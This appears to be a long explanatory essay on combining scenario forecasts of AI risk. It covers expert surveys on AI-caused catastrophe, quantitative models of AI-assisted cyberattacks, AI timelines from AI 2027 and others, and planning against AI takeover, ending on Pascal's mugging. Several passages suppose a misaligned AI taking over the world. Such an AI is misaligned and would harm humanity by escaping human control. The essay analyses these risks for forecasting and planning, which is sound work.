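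The wording of the question also affects the catastrophe term. Respondents who divided 100% among five outcomes gave extremely bad outcomes a mean of 9%. Some of the same researchers also answered a separate question about the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The second figure should be lower, because the event is narrower and the question didn't tell people to assume that machines would surpass them. Having to leave room for four other outcomes probably held the first figure down. The median was 5% both times, so the difference comes from respondents with high estimates, who affect a mean the most.

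The choice of respondents matters even more. The same paper reports a mean of 50.5% for an almost identical question put to the audience of a Harvard event on AI risk before the event began. The audience had chosen to attend an event on that subject, so they were not a random sample.

AI Impacts, the group that ran the 2023 survey, repeated it in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, reports that the median answer to the question about extinction or loss of power had doubled from 5% to 10%. The mean was 18.3%, up by only about an eighth. The typical researcher had become much more worried, but the mean, which is used to calculate an expected value, had changed far less. Across three wordings of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and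 26% gave at least 25%.

Only about 10% of the researchers invited to the later round replied, and the sample probably under-represents people at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to. The mean probability that respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, so opinions have not always moved towards more worry.

### Combining two panels

Surveys of risk within each scenario allow a more careful calculation. In May and June 2026 the LEAP panel estimated the chance of a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the people alive, within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the median expert's figures for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030, but not for moderate progress.

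The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues provide weights for the three scenarios, at 38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0%. If the missing figure for moderate progress is m, the overall chance of a catastrophe by 2050 is

38.6% × 1% + 47.4% × m + 14.0% × 5% = 1.09% + 0.474m

The risk under moderate progress presumably lies somewhere between the other two. Putting m at 1% and then at 5% gives a range for the total, and the same method works for the other dates:

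| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.2% to 0.6% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 1.6% to 3.5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 3.1% to 6.9% |

Rapid progress has the smallest probability of the three scenarios but contributes 0.70 percentage points to the 2050 total, compared with 0.39 for slow progress.

These totals are rough for several reasons. The risks come from AI experts, but the weights come from economists. LEAP's own experts can't supply the weights, because in their early survey they predicted vote shares, not probabilities. The risks are also medians, and the averaging formula is exact only for means. In the survey of AI researchers, the mean was more than three times the median, so a total built from means could be much higher. Finally, experts who think rapid progress is likely may also think it is especially dangerous,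 and taking the weights from other people leaves out that connection.

Changing the weights has a limited effect on the total. The economists gave their answers between October 2025 and February 2026, and a reader might think later events justify weights of 20% for slow progress, 40% for moderate and 40% for rapid. The total for 2050 would then be 2.6% to 4.2%. No weights could put it below 1% or above 5%, because an average can't lie outside the range of the numbers it combines. Anyone who thinks the true risk is 0.01% or 30% must disagree with the panel about what happens within the scenarios.

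Multiplying by severity changes which of LEAP's forecasts look important. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion in damage. If the event killed exactly 50 people, that forecast would contribute 31 expected deaths. If it did exactly $100 billion in damage, equivalent to 10,000 deaths at $10 million per life, the forecast would contribute about 6,200. A catastrophe that just passes the threshold of 10% of humanity would kill about 800 million people, and a 1.6% chance of that contributes more than 12 million expected deaths. The smaller event is about 40 times as likely, but its contribution is about 2,000 times smaller, even at the $100 billion threshold. Real events could be far worse than any of these thresholds. The contributions can't be added together, because a catastrophe would also count as an event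 that kills at least 50 people.

LEAP also covers the benefits of AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, which killed about 2.5 million people in 2023, to kill 1.65 million in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. If this annual difference grows steadily from zero in 2030 to 1.15 million in 2050, rapid progress would prevent about 11.5 million deaths from these diseases by 2050. But it would also raise the chance of catastrophe by four percentage points, which amounts to at least 32 million expected deaths.

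That comparison, which counts against rapid progress, leaves out every other cause of death. To close the gap of roughly 20 million, rapid progress would have to prevent another million deaths a year on average, less than 2% of the about 60 million that occur each year. If the catastrophe killed everyone instead of a tenth of humanity, the expected toll would be ten times as high, and rapid progress would have to prevent about a quarter of all deaths. The answer therefore depends on how much further medicine would advance and how far a catastrophe would exceed its 10% threshold. The arithmetic also assumes that rapid progress causes the differences between the two sets of forecasts, and it counts a death postponed by a few years the same as one postponed by fifty.

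### What one number per scenario hides

The calculations so far have given each scenario a single severity. The economists' forecasts show how much that can conceal. They gave a 61% chance that AI progress up to 2030 would be moderate or rapid, yet they expected the economy of 2050 to look fairly ordinary:

| Outcome in 2050 | Overall forecast | If progress is rapid | 80% range if progress is rapid |
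|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| Share of adults in the labour force | 58% | 55% | 45.5% to 61% |

The economists expected so little change partly because electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity. They also cited shortages of power and chips, and an ageing population. Karger and colleagues calculate that one percentage point of extra growth would still make the economy 25% larger by 2050. The economists also expected the richest tenth of households to own 80% of the country's wealth by then if progress is rapid, a share last seen in 1939.

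The right-hand column shows that even if AI outperforms people at most tasks, the economists gave growth about a 10% chance of falling below 1.0%, far lower than their overall forecast. Some of them mentioned war, social collapse or mass withdrawal from work as ways rapid progress could shrink the economy. "Rapid progress" refers to what AI can do and implies little about whether prosperity follows.

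A standard formula compares the uncertainty within scenarios with the differences between them:

total variance = variance of the scenario averages + average variance within the scenarios

The published figures allow a rough calculation for GDP growth. Rapid progress has a probability of 14%, and average growth in that scenario is one percentage point above the overall forecast, so the gap between rapid progress and everything else contributes about 0.16 to the variance. If the rapid scenario's range of 1.0% to 7.0% comes from a bell curve, growth within that scenario has a variance of about 5.5. Multiplied by 14%, that contributes 0.77, almost five times as much as the gap. The other two scenarios also have internal uncertainty, which would widen the difference.

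Karger and colleagues used the same idea to decompose disagreement between experts. They found that economists disagree about the long-run economy mostly because they have different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to it. Differing beliefs about how fast AI will improve mattered much less, although many people assume they are the main source of disagreement. Most of the disagreement would therefore remain even if every economist assigned the same probabilities to the three scenarios.

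LEAP's cybercrime forecasts follow a similar pattern. The median expert expects reported US losses to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow, and to $70 billion if it is rapid. Experts also see a one-in-four chance that losses will reach at least $93 billion in the rapid scenario. That is $23 billion above the scenario's median forecast, almost as much as the $24 billion difference between the slow and rapid medians.

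A single severity figure gives the right expected value if it is the average across the scenario's possible outcomes. Authors rarely supply the average, though, and instead describe a typical case. Suppose that nine in ten catastrophes in the invented example would have a severity of −100 and one in ten would have a severity of −9,100. The average is −1,000, as in the table. An author who described the typical catastrophe would write −100, and the total would be +0.6 instead of −17.4. Leaving out the worst tenth of catastrophes would change the sign of the total, even though the whole scenario is only 2% likely.

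Averaging growth rates also gives the wrong expected outcome when growth compounds. An economy that is equally likely to grow by 1% or 7% a year has an average growth rate of 4%, which would make it 2.7 times as large after 25 years. But the two possible rates would make it 1.3 or 5.4 times as large, an average of 3.4. An author who cares about the size of the economy should therefore average the sizes, first converting each into welfare if welfare is the concern.

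The practical remedy is to ask for a range within every scenario, or to split any scenario whose range is very wide. For example, "rapid progress" could be split into one scenario in which firms and hospitals adopt the technology quickly and another in which they don't.

### Risk models that multiply several factors

Engineers who assess nuclear reactors have long broken a risk into smaller quantities that are easier to estimate. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at the non-profit SaferAI, adapt this approach to AI in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They object that AI companies' safety policies set limits on what a model can do but don't measure the harm that would follow, so nobody can tell whether the precautions are sufficient.

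For a type of cyberattack, the model multiplies four factors:

annual harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

An attack has to get through several steps, such as breaking into a network and then moving around inside it. Its probability of success is itself the product of each step's probability, given that the previous step succeeded.

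When a model multiplies several factors together, a small increase in each one can greatly increase the total. In an invented example, 100 groups each make ten attempts a year, and each attempt has a 5% chance of causing $1 million of damage, so the expected harm is $50 million a year. If AI raises each of these four factors by 20%, the harm roughly doubles, to $104 million. The same effect applies to the steps within an attack. An attack that needs five steps, each with a 60% chance of success, works 8% of the time. Raising the chance for each step to 70% increases that to 17%.

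In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine such models. They range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by elite state hackers. In between are data theft, the sale of stolen logins, attacks that flood a website with traffic, ransomware against small and large firms, and sabotage of small and large infrastructure sites. For each model, the team first used incident reports and other data to estimate the harm without AI. They then needed to know how the factors would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve security problems up to a given difficulty.

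Nine cybersecurity experts each made 50 estimates for one risk model, ransomware against small firms. Because this was so much work, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, made the estimates for the other eight risk models by playing five different experts. A computer simulation then combined the estimates, taking all the factors in each run from the same expert. This avoids the mistake in *Dissolving AI Risk* of combining optimistic and pessimistic answers from different people.

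In seven of the nine models, AI at the level available in October 2025 raised the expected annual harm. The harm from amateur phishing rose most, because AI can write personalised emails and gather information about targets. An AI system that could solve every problem in the two test sets would raise the harm much further. Depending on the model, the increase came mainly from more attackers or from attacks that were more successful or more damaging. Today's best systems are considerably stronger than those of October 2025, so the estimates for "current" AI are out of date.

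In the other two models, elite espionage and ransomware against large firms, AI appeared to reduce the harm. The simulated experts argued that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But part of the reduction came from the shape of the estimates. The estimates without AI had long upper tails, and the language model often replaced them with narrower, more symmetrical ranges. Cutting off an upper tail lowers the mean even if the typical case stays the same, so this part of the reduction is not evidence that AI hinders attackers.

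The human experts' estimates show how much a tail can matter. For ransomware against small firms, they expected a far larger increase in harm than the simulated experts did, in places more than ten times as large. The two groups nearly agreed on probabilities, which can't exceed 100%, but differed on quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack. In the humans' results, the mean harm was above the 75th percentile, so by their estimates there was at least a 75% chance that the harm would be lower than its expected value.

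Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and list many limitations. Several of them probably make the estimates too low:

- Experts gave ranges for the average damage of an attack, which doesn't capture how bad the worst attacks could be. If damage has a heavy tail, meaning that rare and very large losses supply much of the average, the models will miss part of it.
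- The models treat the number of attackers and the chance of success as separate, although easier attacks should attract more attackers. Suppose AI either leaves 100 attackers with a 5% chance each or creates 300 with a 15% chance each, and both cases are equally likely. The average number of successes is 25, but multiplying the average number of attackers by the average chance gives only 20.
- All harm is in dollars, so deaths from an attack on a power grid or water supply don't appear separately.

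The models' simplifying assumption that defences stay constant works in the opposite direction, because defenders can use AI too. The nine results can't be added up to give the total risk of cyberattacks, because each model covers a narrow kind of attack and many kinds have no model.

Experts could instead estimate the total damage directly, and Murray and colleagues concede that this lets them allow for routes to harm that a step-by-step model leaves out. The main advantage of the step-by-step model is that other people can check it. In one test, the team gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review, three of which they had falsified, and the expert objected to all three. The test had only one reviewer, but nobody could run it on a single figure for total damage.

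### Harms without a precedent

Murray and colleagues chose the nine cyber scenarios from 560 combinations of attacker, target and method, favouring those that had often happened before. They acknowledge that this biases the set towards familiar attacks. Experts had suggested stranger ones, such as an AI agent that attacks self-driving cars with a self-spreading AI program. Murray and colleagues think the bias is acceptable for a forecast of the next 12 months, because new kinds of attack will probably be a small part of the total in that time, but this reasoning is weaker for longer forecasts.

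Multiplication makes the problem worse because the models estimate how much AI increases an existing risk. No amateurs now attack the control systems of uranium plants, so the number of attackers without AI is zero, and multiplying it by any increase still gives zero. Someone has to estimate the number of attackers with AI directly.

Leaving a scenario out of an expected value has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. An author who included only harms with a precedent would drop catastrophe from the invented example, scale up the other four probabilities so they sum to 100%, and report an expected value of about +2.7.

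Political scientist Daniel Carpenter and his co-authors call the habit of inferring future risks only from past ones the Lucretius problem. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes dividing the work of estimating risks between two groups. One group writes detailed stories of disasters that have never happened. The other, made up of insurance underwriters, estimates how often each disaster would occur and how much it would cost. Multiplying the frequency by the average cost gives the expected loss, and the groups then repeat the process with new stories.

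Insurers already use detailed scenarios to estimate severity. The US government's terrorism insurance programme has asked them to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb in Atlanta that spreads radioactive caesium, and it specified the street corner, the wind speed and the amount of explosive. These details make the cost much easier to estimate, but they can also make the attack seem more probable when they actually make it less so, which is the conjunction fallacy. Carpenter and colleagues want the underwriters to work independently of the scenario's writers, which should help, but the underwriters still have to read the scenario. They could estimate the probability of any radioactive attack on an American city before reading it, then use it only to estimate the cost.

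## How should scenarios with different arrival dates be combined?

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level. A complete timeline gives a probability for every possible date, so it is a partition with one scenario for each year and a residual scenario in which AI never reaches that level. Most people who ask about timelines want a single year, but the same timeline can yield several different years.

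### Mode, median and mean

The philosopher Toby Ord's essay *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026) uses a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, as an example. Kokotajlo forecast when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of AI reaching that level by then. His median was 2030, and the middle 80% of his distribution ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

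These dates are far apart because the distribution has a long right tail. AI can't arrive earlier than today, but there is no limit to how late it can arrive.

The mean is later still. Ord doesn't give one, but a rough figure follows from Kokotajlo's probabilities for US presidential terms, which were 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for later. If arrival in the first three terms would come in 2028, 2031 and 2035, and later arrivals would come in 2060 on average, the mean is about 2038. If later arrivals would come in 2100 on average, the mean is about 2047, although the median is still 2030. If there is any chance that AI never reaches the level, the mean isn't finite.

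The mode has a different weakness, since it depends on whether a forecaster divides time into years or presidential terms. Kokotajlo's most likely year fell in the current term, but his most likely term was the next one. A count of scenarios similarly depends on how an author splits them.

Ord argues that no single year sums up a distribution like this. People who hear "four years" will think of three to five years, although Kokotajlo meant anything from one year to more than 25. Some apparent disagreements may also come from people describing different parts of similar distributions. For example, someone who says AI could transform the world within a few years doesn't contradict someone who says it will more likely take 10 or 20.

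Ord's own median arrival date is 2038, with an 80% range from three years to a hundred, for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. Ord thinks everyone should have a similarly broad timeline, because well-informed experts disagree and nobody has a strong reason to assume their own side is right. A simple way to get a broad timeline is to average several experts' distributions, which is again the arithmetic mean of competing models.

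### Why people read AI 2027 as a forecast

Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the AI 2027 team began its first draft in January 2024, but it had moved to 2028 by the time the scenario came out in April 2025. Scott Alexander, one of the writers, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. Other members of the team had later medians, and Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about four in five futures would be slower. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), co-author Lifland said the team aimed to make the story as plausible as possible for something so detailed.

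A reader who saw only the title could easily miss all this. In January 2026, after the team released a new forecasting model, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the team now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s instead of 2027. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objected that several newspapers had compared an old mode with either a new median or the model's output when every input was set to its median. That output can differ from the median output. Some newspapers had also mistaken results based on Lifland's inputs for Kokotajlo's view. The project admitted that it hadn't published its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

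The timelines really had become longer, but by less than the headlines implied. These are the two forecasters' medians for AI at the level of top experts:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

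A scenario tends to date events too early if its author builds it by repeatedly asking what is most likely to happen next, as a commenter noted in the online discussion *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?*. Suppose AI has to pass through three stages, and each takes one year with a probability of 50%, two years with 30% and four years with 20%. An author who always chooses the most likely next step will write a story that lasts three years, but the chance of finishing that quickly is only 12.5%. The most likely total is four years, and the median is six.

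### The latest forecasts

The last row of the table comes from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which moved the medians about a year and a half earlier, mainly because AI had improved faster than expected at long programming tasks. Kokotajlo now thought that the length of the tasks AI could do was doubling every four months instead of every five and a half.

A much larger change followed on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. This is roughly the point at which an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%. These forecasts are conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI development by much.

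The biggest reason for the change was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of help from AI. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check how strong it is. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the update but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

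Naam disagrees more strongly in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, citing data from inside OpenAI and Google which suggest that the tasks AI can handle are much shorter in real work than on benchmarks, and that the gap is growing. This doesn't contradict METR, whose estimate concerns well-specified tasks. But a superhuman AI researcher would have to do the messy parts of research too, so Naam's data are a good reason to expect one later than Lifland and colleagues do.

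The LEAP panel's timeline is far longer. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before METR's estimate. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked when this would happen, if it happened at all, the median expert answered 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters' median was 2047.

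These dates leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century, so it would be a mistake to report that experts see a 50% chance by 2050. Multiplying the probability for each date by 80% gives overall chances of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. This puts the overall median around 2057, although combining medians in this way is only approximate.

Different definitions explain part of the gap between the panel and the AI Futures Project. LEAP's definition requires a system that is commercially available, costs no more than five times as much as human labour, and is recognised by the panel. A company could have a superhuman AI researcher internally well before a system met all three conditions. But definitions alone seem unlikely to account for a gap of three decades.

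### Sooner or later?

New evidence often supports a directional judgement even when nobody trusts the exact dates. Suppose a forecaster considers three scenarios, in which AI research becomes fully automated around 2027, 2035 or 2045. A new report then comes out. The forecaster estimates how likely such a report would have been in each scenario, multiplies by the earlier probability, and divides each product by their total, 0.42:

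| Scenario | Probability before | Likelihood of the report | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short (2027) | 25% | 0.6 | 0.15 | 36% |
| Medium (2035) | 45% | 0.4 | 0.18 | 43% |
| Long (2045) | 30% | 0.3 | 0.09 | 21% |

The forecaster should now expect AI sooner. The chance of arrival by 2027 has risen from 25% to 36%, and the chance by 2035 from 70% to 79%. Medium is still the most likely scenario, so someone who followed only that scenario would wrongly conclude that nothing had changed.

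Only the ratios between the likelihoods matter. Likelihoods of 0.06, 0.04 and 0.03 would give the same result, so a report can be surprising in every scenario and still be weak evidence about which one is true. A report that fits short timelines perfectly is no evidence for them if it fits long timelines equally well. For example, one would expect a slightly better model to be released in all three scenarios.

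Some evidence doesn't clearly favor earlier or later arrival. For example, news that AI companies have borrowed enormous sums would make both a quick breakthrough and a financial crash more likely. If the likelihoods of this news under the short, medium and long scenarios are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.5, the scenarios' probabilities become 30%, 33% and 37%. Short and long both gain at the expense of medium, so the arrival date becomes more uncertain, but its average moves by less than three months.

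Lifland and colleagues did a version of this calculation by filtering their model's simulated futures. They kept those in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 in November 2026, which was their reading of METR's estimate. In those futures, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. When they also required the speed-up to have been 1.2 in May, the forecast moved later, because in the typical future that reached 1.7 by November, the speed-up had grown even faster than that.

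A group's average forecast can shift without much agreement among its members. LEAP asked its panelists in 2025 and again in 2026 how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Among the experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one level. The rise in the average is therefore weak evidence that experts as a whole changed their minds.

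### Why expected updates cancel

A forecaster who expects next month's news to raise the probability of short timelines should raise it today. More exactly, today's probability has to equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold later, weighted by how likely each is:

probability now = P(report) × probability after report + P(no report) × probability after no report

In the example, the report had a 42% chance of appearing. If it hadn't appeared, the probability of short timelines would have fallen to about 17%. The weighted average is 42% × 35.7% + 58% × 17.2% = 25%, which was the forecaster's initial probability.

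The rule doesn't require upward and downward revisions to be equally common. Suppose there is a 4% chance each year of a dramatic sign that AI is about to automate its own development. The sign would raise the probability of short timelines from 25% to 73%, and its absence would lower it to 23%. The forecaster would then move down two percentage points in 24 years out of 25 and up 48 points in the other. Someone who watched for only a few years would probably see only downward revisions, and might conclude that the forecaster was biased towards short timelines.

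Kokotajlo's forecasts followed a similar course. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median moved later four times between January 2024 and January 2026, before the jump in November. In August, even the most aggressive version of the team's model, which used Kokotajlo's inputs, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. If METR's estimate is correct, the result was very unlikely under the model and warranted a correspondingly large update.

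A surprise this large is also evidence that the model is flawed. Suppose the team had been 80% confident in a model that gave the observed speed-up a 4% chance, and 20% confident in another model that gave it a 30% chance. After the observation, their confidence in the first model should fall to 0.032 / (0.032 + 0.06), or about 35%. Lifland and colleagues discussed several possible flaws in their model but reached no strong conclusion about which ones explained the surprise.

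Zvi also criticised the size of the reaction because AI companies had been describing their accelerating progress for months, and he thought many people should have adjusted their timelines then. If people could have predicted roughly what METR would find, most of the update came too late.

The cancelling rule applies to probabilities and means, but not to medians. Kokotajlo gives a 28% chance that the AI in question arrives in the current presidential term and a 35% chance that it arrives in the next. If the current term ends without it, the remaining probabilities grow in proportion. The next term's chance becomes 35 / 72 = 49%, and the median moves from 2030 to about the start of 2033, even though the only new information is that the AI has not arrived yet. So a median that moves later as time passes is not necessarily a sign of bias.

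New evidence can also increase uncertainty about arrival dates. The AI Futures Project expects another year of data to narrow its forecasts on average. But if progress were slow, the forecasts might widen, because the probability would spread over more of the later years.

### Probability multiplied by leverage

Planners need more than a date, because the same work can achieve much more in some scenarios than in others. Leverage is how much good an action does if a given scenario comes true. The planning weight of a scenario is

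planning weight = probability × leverage

This is the expected-value formula from the previous section, applied to the effects of an action instead of to the outlook as a whole.

William MacAskill and Mia Taylor compared leverage across three dates in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). Their scenarios have AI research fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. For work that aims to prevent AI from taking over, they define

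leverage = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

The second factor is easy to overlook. Preventing a takeover achieves less if people are likely to ruin the future anyway, for example through a dictatorship or a war. MacAskill and Taylor measured value on a scale where 0 is the future after an AI takeover and 1 is the best achievable future. Each of them estimated it as a product of four probabilities:

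1. No group of fewer than 20 people gains control of almost all the world's resources.
2. No other catastrophe does lasting damage to civilisation.
3. Enough of the people in power have good values.
4. Those people neither go wrong in working out what they value nor fail to reconcile it with what others want.

For 2027, Taylor's estimate was 76% × 97% × 57% × 50% = 0.21. The results for all three dates were:

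| Research fully automated by the end of | Taylor | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

MacAskill and Taylor concluded that the future is worth about 30–50% more on medium timelines than on short ones, and 55–90% more than on long ones. The 90% figure seems to contain a mistake, because Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.157, not 0.14. Using 0.157 would lower the figure to 75%.

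The two sets of estimates differ nearly fivefold for 2027, mostly because Taylor gave a 57% chance that enough people in power would have good values, while MacAskill gave 16%. This disagreement has little effect on planning, because dividing every value by five leaves the ranking of the dates unchanged.

Short timelines score lower mainly because a very fast transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power, and long ones mainly because China and other authoritarian states would probably have more influence by then. Before the exercise, MacAskill and Taylor expected longer timelines to come out best, and they warn that they could easily have favoured short ones if they had made their estimates on a different day. Their general argument for including the value of the future is much stronger than their specific estimates.

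Here is an invented example that uses the earlier probabilities. A researcher could prepare for any one of the three scenarios:

| Scenario | Probability | Risk reduction (points) | Value of the future | Leverage | Planning weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% | 2 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| Medium | 45% | 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.63 |
| Long | 30% | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.12 |

Short timelines have the highest leverage, but medium timelines have the highest planning weight because they are almost twice as likely. This ranking can change fairly easily. After the report in the earlier example, the probabilities were 36%, 43% and 21%, which give weights of 0.71, 0.60 and 0.09. The researcher should now prepare for short timelines, even though medium timelines are still more likely. In this example, short timelines get more weight than medium ones once they are at least 70% as likely.

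The table assumes that preparing for one date is useless if AI arrives at another. But many projects help in every scenario, and for these the scenarios' weights add up. A general project that achieved 60% of the specialised risk reduction in each scenario would be worth 0.6 × (0.50 + 0.63 + 0.12) = 0.75, more than any specialised project.

### The case for favouring short timelines

People who favour focusing on short timelines give three main reasons. If AI arrives soon, few people will have prepared for it, so each extra person makes more difference. The risk of a takeover is also likely to be higher, which leaves more risk to remove. Planning is easier too, because the world will closely resemble today's, with the same companies and probably the same governments.

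MacAskill and Taylor agree about the neglect and the higher risk but point out that waiting lets resources grow. They estimate that the effective altruism community, which funds and staffs much of the work on AI risk, has grown by 10–25% a year. If that continued, its resources would be 2.1 to 6 times as large in 2035 as in 2027. It would also understand the problem better. But governments and other donors would probably be spending far more by then, so the community's contribution might matter less.

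Their advice depends on what someone has to offer. Experienced researchers and policy specialists who can start immediately should probably focus on short timelines, provided they could remove at least 30–50% more risk there than in medium timelines. Donors should focus on scenarios closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in a year or two. A slower transition might also give donors time to pay for many AI systems that can do research roughly as well as people and are still under human control.

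The ranking changes for work that tries to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups. This work helps only if AI doesn't take over, so its leverage is the improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding a takeover. If that chance were 60% on short timelines and 80% on long ones, the same improvement would be worth a third more on long timelines. MacAskill and Taylor tentatively recommend that people who do this work plan for dates like 2045, though they are unsure whether the achievable improvement will be larger or smaller by then.

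One reader of the note on the forum where Forethought also posted it agreed that the community neglects medium and long timelines, and suspected that social pressure was part of the cause. If they are right about the neglect, it is no longer a reason to favour short timelines, because an extra researcher would make more difference working on the timelines that others neglect.

### Ord's case for a portfolio

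Ord wants people to collectively spread their work across possible arrival dates. Governments, academics and civil society should hedge against early arrival by giving it more attention than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for it. Ord suspects that people who already work on AI risk have gone beyond hedging and are in effect betting on early arrival.

Anyone who makes that bet gives up projects that take years to produce results, such as founding a research field or training students. Ord's example is a book, which takes about five years to have an effect. Ord gave transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving within five years, so a book would keep 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Ord guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should stick with it about half the time.

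The break-even point is simple to calculate if a quick alternative would pay off whatever happens. A slow project with R times the value of the quick one is still the better choice if

chance that AI arrives first < 1 − 1/R

A slow project worth 1.5 times as much is better only if that chance is below 33%, but one worth three times as much is better as long as the chance is below 67%. Ord notes that a person's best option is often several times better than the second best, so some slow projects can be worth choosing even if timelines are quite short.

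One critic agreed that timelines should be broad but still thought most people should focus on early arrival. The critic gave full automation of AI research a 25% chance within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. At 50%, a book would have to be worth twice as much as the quick alternative. The critic also argued that work for short timelines usually remains useful if AI arrives late, whereas work for long timelines tends to be less useful if AI arrives early. This argument is good for many technical projects but weaker for plans built around particular companies or politicians, who may have lost their influence by 2035.

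Another critic doubted that people who work on AI risk are well hedged against early arrival. Much of their research would take too long to finish if timelines are short, and the critic thought too few of them were trying to slow AI development. Counting everyone who talks about short timelines would therefore exaggerate how much useful preparation is under way.

Ord's essay came out eight months before the November forecasts, and a reader who accepts those forecasts should shift the portfolio towards quick projects. But even then, Zvi rejected both extremes. He argued that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it has no fallback in case the crucial events come later.

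The order of the work also matters. If 2027 passes without automated AI research, the invented probabilities for medium and long timelines become 60% and 40%, and anyone who had prepared for 2027 can switch to later dates. Preparation for 2027 can't wait, so short timelines deserve somewhat more effort now than their planning weight suggests. Some preparation for later dates can't wait either, because a research field that takes ten years to build will be ready for 2035 only if someone has already started on it.

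## How much should one unlikely, extreme scenario count?

Multiplying a scenario's probability by its severity lets an unlikely scenario outweigh a likely one, however small its probability, if it is severe enough. Suppose someone adds a sixth scenario to the invented example, with a probability of one in a million and a severity of −1 billion, and lowers the probability of slow gains by the same negligible amount. If −1,000 stands for the deaths of everyone alive, −1 billion stands for 8 quadrillion deaths, so the scenario would have to include the loss of a vast number of future lives.

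The new scenario contributes 0.000001 × −1,000,000,000 = −1,000, and the expected value falls from −17.4 to −1,017.4. The other five scenarios now hardly affect the total. Eliminating the 2% chance of catastrophe would raise the expected value by about 20 points. Cutting the chance of the new scenario from 1 in a million to 0.98 in a million would raise it by the same amount, although nobody could detect such a change. If the true chance is 1 in 100 million, the new scenario's contribution shrinks from −1,000 to −10.

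### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, described this problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger asks for five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill an enormous number of people. The number is far larger than the number of atoms in the known universe, but it takes only a few symbols to write in a special notation. The threat is almost certainly a lie, but naming a bigger number makes it only slightly less plausible, so the stakes can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. Yudkowsky worried that such threats could dominate the behaviour of an AI designed to maximise expected value, because it would have no instinct to dismiss them.

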